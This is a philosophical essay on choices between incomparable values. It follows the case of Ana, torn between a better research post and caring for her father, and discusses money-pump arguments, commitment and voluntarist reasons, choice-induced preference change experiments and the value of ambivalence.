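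Ana might likewise decide that her father matters more. But her new belief would be about her own values, whereas Alpha's is about who he will be. Whether a person can make a belief about her own values true by committing to it is a separate question. Williams also offers a more modest version, in which the score only records how she has chosen to act. This version would keep her from swapping down just as well, but would leave her values as unsettled as before.

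### Whether the past should bind her

If the score is only a record, it is unclear why Ana should obey it. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory and argues that how a person should act at a given time depends on her state at that time. Moss argues that we should understand people torn between two interpretations of a decision as we do people torn between incommensurable values. On this view, Ana, who is torn between values, is a model for Alpha.

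Suppose another woman has the same values as Ana and is also staying near an ailing father, but has never had a better post to give up. The employer now offers both women the ordinary post. On Williams's view, only the other woman may accept it, although the two have the same options and care about the same things. Judging each decision by the person's present state avoids this unequal treatment. It also lets people change their minds, which Williams's running score may not, since he gives no general rule for when a person may reset it. It would be harsh to tell Ana that she can't take a post this year because of how she chose ten years ago.

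The drawback is that nobody can fault either swap when she makes it, even though the two together leave her worse off by her own standards. Levi was willing to accept a drawback of this kind. According to Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Levi thought that an argument from a sure loss has force only when the choices that lead to the loss are made at one time, not when they are spread over time, a view Rabinowicz rejects.

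The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If Ana remembers giving up the better post, that memory is part of her present state, so even someone who judges each decision separately can let her take it into account. Moss's approach rules out letting a past choice bind her regardless of what is now in her mind.

### The money-pump argument for completeness

Some philosophers go further and conclude from sequences like Ana's that she shouldn't have unranked options at all. They use an argument called a money pump. In the classic case, a lecturer prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers, and after three swaps he is back where he started and $60 poorer. The case is meant to show that circular preferences are irrational.

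Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, extends the method to completeness, the requirement that, of any two options, a person must like at least one at least as much as the other. Someone who meets it may be indifferent between two options but can't leave them unranked. Gustafsson's first case has the same form as Ana's swaps, and he concedes that it makes a poor swindle, because the victim may simply stop after the first swap. But he thinks it shows that the first swap is irrational if she knows what is coming. He argues as follows:

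1. It is irrational to give up the better post and end up with the ordinary one.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational. By then the better post is gone, so it is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should matter.
4. So the first swap is irrational. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the person actually does later, it is irrational even if she then refuses the ordinary post.

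The general lesson is a principle of precaution: don't give up an option if you might end up with something worse and couldn't end up with anything better. Gustafsson uses this to construct a sequence in which the loss is certain. For Ana, it could consist of four offers, all of which she knows about in advance:

1. Take the better post with a small pay cut, or go on.
2. Take the ordinary post, or go on.
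3. Stay near her father, or go on.
4. Take the better post at full pay, or stay near her father with slightly less money.

Suppose that the better post is still better than the ordinary one after the pay cut, and that she can't rank any version of going against either version of staying. She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, she might choose either option. At the third, declining might leave her at home with less money and couldn't bring her anything better than staying, so by precaution she should stay. At the second, she is therefore choosing between the ordinary post and staying, and might choose either. At the first, declining might leave her with the ordinary post and couldn't bring her anything better than the post with the pay cut. So she accepts the pay cut, although she could have had full pay by turning down three offers and accepting the fourth.

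### Remembering what one turned down

This caution is somewhat odd, because Ana accepts a pay cut to avoid a bad choice she would be free not to make. In the simpler case, the principle implies that she must not give up the better post to be with her father if she knows the employer will later offer her the ordinary post, even though she can refuse it.

She can avoid both losses by remembering her past choices and never taking an option that is worse, on every admissible weighting, than one she has already turned down. If she gives up the better post to stay with her father, she will then refuse the ordinary post and remain with him. In the four-offer case, she can turn down the first three offers because she knows she won't choose to stay with less money at the fourth, having already turned down staying with more. She therefore has no need to accept an earlier offer as a precaution, and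 she gets the better post at full pay.

Gustafsson would object that her policy makes a choice depend on options that no longer exist. He calls people who escape a pump by sticking to a plan "resolute", and argues that this approach has problems when worked out in detail. But people usually object to honoring sunk costs because it leads to worse choices, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Remembering past options never makes Ana do that. When she refuses the ordinary post, she keeps an option that is no worse by her own standards.

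This is also why memory is a better defence for Ana than for the lecturer. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences treats people as if they had no memory. But at the last swap, the lecturer prefers the contract the dean is offering to the one he holds, so if he refuses because of what he remembers, he acts against a preference, whereas Ana has no preference to act against.

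The second premise of Gustafsson's argument is also open to doubt. A note in *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a counter-example from Rabinowicz, who imagines a person undecided between two complete rankings. One puts staying first, then the better post, then the ordinary post, and the other puts staying last. Each swap is right on one of the rankings, so neither is prohibited, but making both swaps is wrong on both rankings. Gustafsson replies that a ban on making both is useless if there is no single moment at which it steers the person away from doing so. But a person who remembers the first swap can apply the ban when the second offer arrives.

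Ana's policy is also less demanding than Williams's running score. Suppose that, after she has given up the better post to stay, a second laboratory makes an offer she hadn't foreseen, which scores 9.9 for her work and 2.5 for her father. It beats staying only when *w* is above about 0.485. Under the running score she has already ruled out every *w* above 0.48, so she must refuse. Under her own policy she can accept, because the new offer beats the post she gave up when *w* is above about 0.56. She would end up with something she could reasonably have chosen from all three at the start. The running score is therefore too strict if the aim is only to avoid ending up with less than she could have had.

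Neither policy protects her from every loss. If she gives up the better post and then can't stay, she may have to settle for the ordinary post. But anyone can lose out through bad luck, and Gustafsson himself holds that a money pump reveals irrationality only if the victim knows the whole set-up in advance.

It isn't clear that Ana violates completeness. She does if going and staying are incomparable or on a par. But if "better" is vague, each way of making it precise ranks all her options, and no fact settles which ranking is hers. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that this difference matters for transitivity, the related requirement that if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you must like A at least as much as C. The standard money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if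 they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate. Ana could swap her way to a worse option on either account, so remembering her earlier choices is useful in both cases.

Even if the argument for completeness succeeded, it would not settle what Ana should do about the post. She could satisfy completeness by fixing *w* at 0.45, which would mean staying, or at 0.55, which would mean going. Either value would protect her equally well from the pump.

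## Whether a later choice can settle the matter

Nothing in Ana's standpoint requires her to set the weight on her work at 0.45 rather than 0.55, but she might do it anyway. Suppose she decides that her father comes first, turns the post down, and a year later is sure she was right. Whether her decision supplied the missing fact depends on what we think the decision did.

### Revealing, creating and vindicating

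A choice might reveal how a person had already ranked her values. Perhaps Ana had ranked her father higher all along and found this out only when she heard herself refuse the post. A view that ties reasons to a person's standpoint can accept this, and it must happen often. But in that case her values had already settled the matter, and her decision only gave her evidence of what they were.

A choice might also change what Ana has reason to do from then on. If her reasons follow from what she values, and deciding changes what she values, then deciding changes her reasons. A Humean can accept this, because on the Humean view a value doesn't need a good origin to give her reasons. Ana cares about her work partly because she happened to have a good teacher, and a value that began with a decision can count as much as one that began with luck.

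The boldest claim is that a choice can make itself right in retrospect, so that on the evening Ana decided, she already ought to have chosen to stay. This is much harder for a Humean to accept. On Street's formula, a judgment about Ana's reasons that evening must withstand scrutiny from the standpoint she had then, from which neither option ranked first. A year later she can truthfully say that staying was better by her present values, but if she had gone, she might have said the same about going. If either choice would have justified itself, that gave her no reason to prefer one when she had to choose.

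She can get some of the result described in the retrospective claim without changing the past if she settles her values a moment before she acts on them. The act would then be right by her standpoint at the time, although nothing had required her to settle her values that way. Ruth Chang has worked out how this could happen.

### Commitment and drift

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, asks you to imagine that a man called Harry needs a kidney. You have no special reason to give him one of yours if he is only the barista who makes your coffee, but you may have such a reason if you have committed yourself to him. This commitment is not a promise, because a promise has to be communicated to someone, and you can commit to Harry without his knowing. Chang also argues that it isn't a belief, a desire, an emotion or a plan. It isn't a belief, for instance, because other people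 could share all your evidence that Harry is wonderful without being committed to him.

In her view, a commitment is an act of will that makes something a reason for you. She compares it to stipulating that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful", which gives the word that meaning when you use it. You can likewise will that Harry's interests be reasons for you. Once you commit to him, the full bedpan beside his hospital bed, which used to be the nurses' problem, strikes you as a reason to get up and empty it. You can commit without being conscious of it, and you may discover only years later that you did.

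Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, uses the same idea to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach. She thinks acts of will explain the difference well, and passive facts about their psychology don't.

Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, from "voluntarist" reasons, which people create by willing. You can create a voluntarist reason only when your given reasons run out. This happens when they favor neither option and the two are not equal, as in cases of parity, or when they favor one option but it is indeterminate by how much. Even then, a commitment can never reverse a verdict that the given reasons support. Suppose you are a cancer researcher close to a vaccine, and the anaesthetic for donating a kidney to Harry would dull the creativity you need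 to finish it. If you have most reason to keep your kidney, committing to Harry gives you a real reason to donate it, but you still ought to keep it.

People can also take an option without committing to it. Someone from a long line of lawyers, for example, may drift into law. Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a talk in which Chang said that you can drift into a relationship with Harry, and even choose it intentionally, without committing to a life together. He then remains on a par with Tom and Dick. If Ana lets the employer's deadline pass while she is still torn, she will have drifted into staying near her father, and on Chang's view she will have no new reason to stay.

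In the same talk, Chang argued that a machine could predict how a person would commit but could not replace the commitment. This follows from any view that the choice creates the fact. Even a correct prediction in March that Ana will commit to her father in April doesn't make it true in March that he comes first.

### Policies and bestowed weights

Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, describes self-governing policies, which are less dramatic than acts of will. Chang summarises such a policy as an intention to treat a desire as providing a justifying reason when one deliberates. Ana could adopt a policy of giving her father's needs a weight of at least 0.55 whenever they conflict with her work. Bratman introduced these policies to explain what makes up a person's standpoint in deliberation, so they suit a Humean well.

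Chang objects that they can't explain how a commitment creates a reason. If something isn't already a reason, a policy of treating it as one is a kind of pretence, and a clear-eyed person couldn't keep it up. If it is already a reason, the policy doesn't explain why. This objection is strong if reasons have their weights whatever Ana thinks, but weaker if her attitudes determine the weights, because the policy is one of those attitudes. Her father's needs are already a reason for her, but they have no exact weight, only a range from 0.4 to 0.6. She isn't pretending when she adopts the policy, because it doesn't contradict any exact weight they already had.

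With the scores used earlier, the policy would settle her choice in favor of staying. It leaves the weight on work between 0.4 and 0.45, and in that range staying scores at least 6.3, the original post at most 5.7, and splitting the year 5.8.

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that reasons often have no precise weights until a person bestows them while deciding. He compared a decision to a legal precedent, which guides later cases without binding them absolutely. If Ana decides for her father, she will apply the weights behind that decision to the next conflict, though she may revise them. Nozick added that the weights a decision bestows can also support bestowing them. But that doesn't show that Ana decided correctly, because the opposite weights could have supported the opposite decision equally well. Carlsmith's complaint that self-ratification is too easy to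 achieve applies here too.

Acts of will, policies and bestowed weights can all narrow the range of Ana's admissible weightings. An agreed verdict holds on every weighting in the range, so it still holds when the range narrows. A decision that only narrows the range can therefore settle an open choice, but it can't overturn an agreed verdict. However Ana commits, giving up both her work and her father still comes last. This closely matches Chang's rule that voluntarist reasons never reverse given ones, and a Humean can derive it without assuming any reasons from outside Ana's standpoint.

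### Choosing with nothing to match

Carlsmith argues that anyone who ties value to a person's own attitudes will need choices of this kind. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he considers the view that you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Suppose you now have full information and ask what you should do. On this view, you should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation. But you are already in it, and you would try to do what you should, so you have to ask again what that is.

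You can escape the circle by choosing, and on this view any choice you make will be right. The habit of looking for a standard to match keeps you in the circle. Carlsmith concludes that people need a type of choice that is "creating, rather than trying to conform".

He acknowledges that some views avoid the circle by relying on attitudes that arise without a decision, such as desires. Ana could consult her desires if they settled the matter. But in an open choice, she has already consulted everything in her standpoint, including her desires, and found no answer for her choice to match.

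Carlsmith goes further than Chang. He thinks a person could reject their ideal self even if every good way of reflecting led to the same one. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that the friend's idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to accept Voldemort's authority.

That is easy to accept about Voldemort, but partly because the friend's present values count against becoming him. If Ana could override anything her own values imply just by choosing otherwise, she could never be wrong about her reasons, and the theory was meant partly to allow for such errors. She needs only the freedom to create an answer where her values don't supply one.

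### Whether reasons would be too easy to make

If an act of will can create a reason, it seems that people could give themselves reasons to do anything. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Chang herself raises this objection about intentions, since you can't acquire a reason to give away a kidney merely by intending to. The philosopher Jerry Cohen raised a similar objection to Korsgaard's Kantian theory, on which all practical reasons come from the will. He argued that, on such a theory, a Mafioso could will himself sufficient reason to shoot a rival in the kneecaps.

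Chang replies that the Mafioso can create *a* reason to shoot, but that his given reasons against it will always outweigh it. A Humean can't simply borrow this reply, because on a Humean view the Mafioso's standpoint is the only source of his reasons. If his standpoint rules out shooting, a commitment that can only narrow the range won't permit it. If his standpoint already favors shooting, he had the reason before he willed anything. This is the old problem of Caligula, and bootstrapping doesn't make it worse. A Mafioso who is genuinely torn is more troubling, because he could commit to shooting and a Humean could not say that he was wrong.

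Street's test explains why a decision can settle the weight on Ana's work at 0.55 but not at 0.9, a difference that may otherwise seem arbitrary. Ana's other judgments, including those about what she would never do to her father for the sake of her career, rule out a weight of 0.9. To adopt it, she would have to abandon those judgments too, and so change her mind about much more than the post.

A harder question is what the act of will consists of. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons seems mysterious, and argues that appeals to social practices, normative principles, human interests or values can't adequately explain it. A Humean finds this power less mysterious because, if reasons come from attitudes, a new attitude can bring a new reason.

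But that explanation works only if the commitment changes the person's attitudes, and Chang denies that it must. She describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband, doesn't want to help him, sees no special value in the marriage and isn't disposed to give his interests any weight. Chang thinks this woman may still be committed to him. A Humean should doubt that she is, at least in any sense that gives her reasons. By the same standard, Ana can't put her father first through an inner declaration that doesn't change how she thinks about anything.

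### Commitment and the coin

Nothing in Ana's standpoint favors committing to her father over committing to her work, so a commitment may seem no better than a coin toss. Chang replies that Ana can explain why she should commit at all, since it is good to have some control over her reasons instead of leaving them to a coin. But Chang thinks it makes no sense to ask why Ana should will one consideration to be a reason and not another, just as it makes no sense to ask why "glig" should have one meaning and not another.

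The comparison with "glig" is not reassuring, because nobody suffers if an invented word gets the wrong meaning, but Ana's father will be lonelier if she goes. A better reply is that Ana can explain either commitment, by citing her father's illness if she stays or her research if she goes. But she can't cite anything that makes one explanation better than the other, so to that extent the commitment is arbitrary.

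A commitment still differs from a coin toss in its later effects. A toss settles what Ana does this month but leaves her values unchanged. If the laboratory makes the same offer again in the spring, the choice is still open and she might as well toss again. If she has committed to her father, her values now determine her answer, and they also bear on other choices, such as whether to look for work closer to home. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how a choice can be creative without being arbitrary, but he says people aren't indifferent in such choices, as they would be between two identical bales of hay.

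In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang forbids coin tosses only between options that are on a par, and she allows people to choose arbitrarily when a relevant concept is vague. So if "better" is vague for Ana, even Chang would let her toss the coin. That is awkward for anyone who thinks Ana's difficulty is a kind of vagueness, but a Humean can accept it and recommend commitment on practical grounds. Commitment would save Ana from reopening the question with every phone call, and it would help protect her from a series of swaps that ends with the ordinary post.

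### Whether a commitment can be mistaken

People do regret their commitments, and presumably they are sometimes right to. Chang's view allows for this, because an act of will may fail to create a reason, or may create one that other reasons outweigh. She compares two women with violent husbands, Jill, who has committed herself to her husband, and Jane, who has not. Chang thinks Jill's commitment somewhat reduces her reason to leave, but that she still has most reason to leave. Failing to commit can also be a mistake, and Chang suggests that a parent who never commits to his child may be making one.

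Ana could be mistaken in ordinary ways. She might commit to her work, forgetting that she promised to stay until her father's operation. Or she might commit to staying without asking whether he would be happy to move with her. In both cases her choice was less open than she thought. If she overlooked nothing and still regrets her decision, then either her values have changed since or the commitment never took hold. She may have good reason to do something different now, but she did not choose wrongly from the standpoint she had then.

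She could also withdraw the commitment, since she made it by an act of will. Chang answers the worry that this makes commitments worthless by pointing out that withdrawing can still have bad consequences, because commitments affect other people. If Ana's father has turned down a place in sheltered housing because he is counting on her, she still has a reason to stay even if she loses her resolve. A teenager can give up a devotion to a distant celebrity with little effect on anyone else, because nobody relied on it.

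This is true, but it also makes commitment look less special, because Ana's father may rely on her just as much if she merely drifts into staying. Some of the strongest reasons to stick with a choice come from other people's reliance on it, whether or not an act of will came first.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

All these accounts assume that deciding can change what a person values. Psychologists have been testing a version of that assumption since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance became the best-known explanation. According to the theory, people feel discomfort because the rejected item has good points and the chosen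 one has bad points, and they relieve it by changing their evaluations.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose you slightly prefer a Monet print to a Chagall, but in a hurry you rank the Chagall seventh and the Monet ninth. If someone then lets you choose one, you will probably take the Monet. When you rank the prints again, you will probably put the Monet higher than before. It will look as if choosing the Monet made you like it more, but the choice only revealed a preference that your first ranking had missed.

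They tested this by changing when people chose. Eighty people ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. In the group that chose first, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the group that had not yet chosen, the prints they would later choose and reject moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

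In a second experiment, 100 people had more reason to care about their choice because they expected to receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when people chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 when they chose after it. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). Choosing may have had a real effect, but almost half of the movement appeared even when people had not yet chosen.

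Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof that the standard design produces this illusion. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be recovered. The two experiments don't depend on the proof, because for half of the participants the seventh and ninth prints moved apart in the rankings before the participants had chosen between them.

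Later researchers looked for designs in which a choice could not reveal a preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be there. The researchers then told participants that the names of two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose the one on the left or right. In fact, only meaningless symbols flashed up. After each choice, the screen displayed two destinations, with a star above the one the person had supposedly chosen. In most trials, the person had given both the same rating.

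The ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose afterwards, while the ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither set of ratings changed significantly. The samples were small and the holidays were imaginary, but people's existing preferences can't have guided their choices, because the options they chose between were strings of symbols.

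Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) give the best overall estimate in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They combined 43 studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's problem, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though only modestly.

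The effect may be largest where options are close. Holden (2009), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, asked participants to compare items directly. He found no change in preference after they chose between items when they considered one more attractive, and possibly a weak change when they considered both equally attractive. Ana's options aren't equally good, but neither is better, so her choice is closer to the second case.

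Dissonance theory itself is more doubtful. In another of its classic experiments, people write an essay in favor of a view they reject. The theory predicts that those who believe they chose freely to write it will move towards that view. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss their own attempt to replicate this effect, which did not find it, and criticise dissonance research more widely for small samples and a lack of open practices. Their result doesn't directly affect the free-choice studies, which use a different method, but it is a reason to be less confident that dissonance explains those studies' findings.

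### Defending a choice one did not make

Some experimenters have gone further and misled people about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than a third of the 120 swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only at the end. When they didn't notice, they typically defended the choice they hadn't made.

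The participants then saw all the pairs again, with no swaps. They picked the face they had originally chosen 93.3% of the time if the pair had not been swapped earlier, but only 56.6% of the time if it had. When they had not detected the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not. At the end, they also rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. On average, they rated the faces they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected ones in the ordinary pairs, but only 0.2 points higher in the swapped pairs.

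Johansson and colleagues argue that this design answers Chen and Risen, because the experimenter decided which choices to reverse. An existing preference can't explain why people moved towards a face they had just turned down.

Liking a face is very different from caring about a father. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on political views, which people take more seriously. In the first experiment, 140 people stated their views on political issues, and the experimenters secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only half of the changes, and their attitudes were still shifted a week later. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies that used choice blindness to manipulate religious attitudes.

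It is less clear how often participants actually miss the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a December 2025 study from the University of Tübingen and the University of Zurich, measured people's pupils during the swaps. It reports that pupils widened whether or not people mentioned the swap, and concludes that people are often reluctant to report a mismatch they have detected. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

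Some participants, then, may be going along with an experimenter who seems competent. If so, their later choices could partly reflect a wish to seem consistent, which would make these studies weaker evidence that values changed. The studies would still be evidence that being told what you chose by someone you trust can influence what you choose next.

### Values that shift during a decision

Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and others have found that people's evaluations can start to shift before they decide. As people begin to favor one option, they reinterpret the remaining considerations to fit it. Researchers have reported such shifts in legal, medical, consumer and employment decisions.

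Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, measured the shift as it happened. They asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks on a scale from 1 to 100 and then choose between 50 pairs. One group clicked on the snack they preferred. A second group rated both snacks again while looking at the pair, then clicked on one. A third group only gave the new ratings, which showed their preference. Everyone rated all the snacks again at the end.

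By the time people chose, the ratings of the snacks in each pair had moved apart by an average of 4.0 points in the second group and 6.5 in the third. At the end, only about 2 points of this remained, roughly the same as in the group that had simply clicked. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to rule out the illusion that Chen and Risen had described.

They think the shift helps people decide, since larger shifts went with faster and more confident choices. They also think some of the shift occurs because people start with a rough idea of how much they like something and make it more precise by comparing it with an alternative. The final ratings predicted people's choices better than the initial ones did, which supports this. But the part of the shift that soon disappeared looks more like a temporary exaggeration than a discovery.

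The same could happen to Ana. As she leans towards staying, the post may start to look duller, and her father's company more precious, than they did a month ago. She may feel that her values now fit together, when some of that feeling comes from the leaning itself. Waiting could help her tell how much of it does. Lee and Holyoak cite earlier studies in which such shifts faded over about ten days, or within fifteen minutes when other tasks distracted people.

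### How much later approval proves

Suppose Ana says a year later that she was right to stay. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely she was to say so even if she had chosen wrongly. Imagine that people approve of their choice 90% of the time when it was right by their earlier values, and 80% of the time when it was wrong. If we initially thought Ana was equally likely to have been right or wrong, her approval raises the probability that she was right only from 50% to about 53%. The more choosing something leads people to value it, the closer these two approval rates will be, and the weaker approval will be as evidence.

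Regret is more informative. With the same figures, people regret a right choice 10% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so if Ana regrets staying, the probability that she was right falls from 50% to about 33%. If people tend to grow fonder of what they choose, regret is better evidence because it occurs despite that tendency. Neither feeling can show which option was right if the choice was truly open, because there was no such fact.

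The experiments also don't show that a decision could transform someone like Ana. Most of them concern snacks, posters, faces and imaginary holidays, and they mainly measure how much people like something, not how much they judge it to matter. The studies of political attitudes come closer to that, and they suggest that judgments can shift too. The experiments support the idea that choosing can change a person's standpoint, but they also suggest that the choice needn't be a deliberate commitment. People who got Greece by pressing the left-hand button hadn't committed themselves wholeheartedly to Greece. Ana's values might likewise come to centre on her father even if she only drifted into staying.

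Anyone who prompts her to choose may therefore affect what she values afterwards. This could be an employer who sets a deadline, a friend who tells her she has obviously made up her mind, or an AI system that asks her to pick an option and explain it. Her being happy with the result is not enough to justify what they did.

In experiments by Sharot and colleagues, people's ratings changed when they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer openly chose for them. If this holds for larger decisions, a further danger is that an adviser who steers Ana while letting her think the decision was entirely hers could change her values more than one who openly decides for her. It would be fairer to ask whether Ana, by the values she had beforehand, would have agreed to face the choice at that time and in that form.

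## Reasons for leaving a conflict unresolved

The argument about Ana starts from her standpoint once it is coherent, and she could make it coherent in several ways. She could also leave the conflict unresolved. She would still have to take the post or turn it down, because the employer needs an answer. But she could go on valuing both her work and her father without ranking them, as many people seem to do with their own conflicts. Whether that is a mistake depends on what coherence is for.

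### Frankfurt's case for an undivided will

The best-known case against living with an unresolved conflict comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Like Street, he thought that what a person should care about depends on what they already care about. Frankfurt (2005), in *I. Taking Ourselves Seriously II. Getting It Right*, starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether they want to have it. He imagines a man who adores his son and suddenly feels an impulse to kill him. In Frankfurt's view, because the man rejects the impulse, it gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. A desire gives a person reasons only if he "identifies" with it, or accepts it as his own. His will is free when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

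An addict who hates his craving is entirely on one side of his conflict, so Frankfurt counts him as wholehearted. A person is ambivalent when she identifies with both sides. Ana accepts both her ambition and her attachment to her father as her own, so whichever she acts on, she isn't wholly behind what she does.

Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* collects Frankfurt's objections to ambivalence from his earlier books, where he calls it "a disease of the will". He argues that it pulls people in contrary directions, so they act ineffectively. He also compares it to holding contradictory beliefs, at least one of which must be false. *In Praise of Ambivalence* reports that philosophers who share his view also object that ambivalent people can't fully affirm their choices and so lose a source of meaning.

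If Ana spends her time at the laboratory and the hospital wishing she were at the other, she will do little good in either place. But Frankfurt's lectures offer her no new remedy. He holds that nobody can start or stop loving something just by deciding to, and that wholeheartedness is no easier to control. When two loves conflict, he recommends learning more about each, since one often turns out to matter more, but Ana has already tried that.

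He also says that wholehearted love settles what a person should care about. But to keep the discussion simple, he first assumes that lovers are never ambivalent, though he admits that real people often are. He addresses Ana's case only in a footnote, where he says that someone with an irreducible inner conflict must either cut off part of himself or endure the turmoil. That makes ambivalence sound unpleasant, but it doesn't show that the ambivalent person has made a mistake.

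### Wanting a child and wanting not to have one

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence is sometimes the appropriate response. They define a person as ambivalent about something if she wants it to happen, also wants it not to happen, and judges neither outcome better. An addict who wants a drug but judges that it would be better to stay off it isn't ambivalent in this sense.

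Their main case is someone deciding whether to have a child. She wants to care for a person from the very beginning of their life, and she is curious about what her child would be like. She also wants to sleep through the night and go on spontaneous holidays, and she worries that the child might be miserable. She has considered all of this and still can't say which would be better. The argument that her state of mind suits her situation runs:

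1. Having a child would be good in some respects, and so would not having one.
2. It is fitting to want whatever is good in some respect.
3. So it is fitting for her to want both.
4. It can also be reasonable for her not to judge either outcome better.

Something can be good in one respect and bad in another. A person who wanted only to have a child, for example, would be missing what is good about life without one. Conflicting values differ in this way from contradictory beliefs, because a claim can't be true in one respect and false in another.

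A Humean can accept the argument if "good" means good by the person's own values. By Ana's values, the post is good for her work and bad for her father, so her mixed feelings accurately reflect those values.

Feldman and Hazlett support the last step by describing four situations in which it is reasonable not to decide which option is better. The options may seem equally good, there may seem to be no fact about which is better, the person may be unable to tell, or the choice may change the values by which she would judge it. If Ana's choice is open, there is no fact about which option is better, so she would be wrong to conclude that going is better, however much relief that might bring. If someone merely can't tell which option is better, however, new information could make it unreasonable for her to stay undecided.

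Becoming wholehearted can also make things worse. Suppose the woman decides that she really wants a child and dismisses her other desire as a fear of the unknown. That desire may persist, and she will then be fighting something in herself that she has disowned. Feldman and Hazlett also describe John, who grew up in an Inuit community with an annual whale hunt and came to care deeply about animals at college. He thinks anyone wholeheartedly for or against the hunt is missing something. Feldman and Hazlett add that a wholehearted John would, in a significant sense, not be John. That seems exaggerated, since people can give up a value and remain themselves. But to become wholehearted, he would have to stop caring about something he now thinks matters, and inner harmony alone seems a poor reason to do that.

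They also answer Frankfurt's complaint that there is no truth about what an ambivalent person really wants. When a man is going bald, there may be a period when there is no fact about whether he is bald, but that doesn't make his life worse. In the same way, it needn't be bad for Ana that there is no fact about which of her values comes first.

In the paper about the child, Feldman and Hazlett conclude that emotional conflict is often worth seeking out and celebrating. Their arguments support the weaker claim that people who already have good reasons for wanting two incompatible things needn't get rid of either desire.

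Patricia Marino argues in *On essentially conflicting desires* that conflicts between desires that could never all be fulfilled are common, and no worse for a person than conflicts that depend on circumstances. John has the first kind of conflict, since his community could never both hunt the whale and spare it, while Ana's would disappear if the laboratory were near her father's house. Nobody would tell Ana to care less about her father just because the laboratory is abroad. If Marino is right, John has no more reason than Ana to give up one of his values, even though his conflict may seem worse. *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self* (Marino, 2011) discusses inconsistency in what people value.

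### What remains after the choice

Suppose Ana takes the post. On the plane, she is sorry to be leaving her father and decides to phone him every evening. Both reactions make sense only if she still values being near him, so she has acted on one value while still holding the other.

Bernard Williams (not the Williams who proposed the running score) discussed such reactions in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", which contrasts conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. A person who discovers that one of her beliefs is false can drop it without missing it. But if she can satisfy only one of two desires, she may still regret not satisfying the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought that ethical life was too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture.

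Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires. Someone who ought to do each of two things, but can do only one, may act for the best and still leave a real obligation unmet. Philosophers call this unmet obligation a moral remainder. It can give her a reason to apologise or make amends, and it can make regret appropriate even if she would make the same choice again. So Ana's regret on the plane isn't evidence that she chose wrongly.

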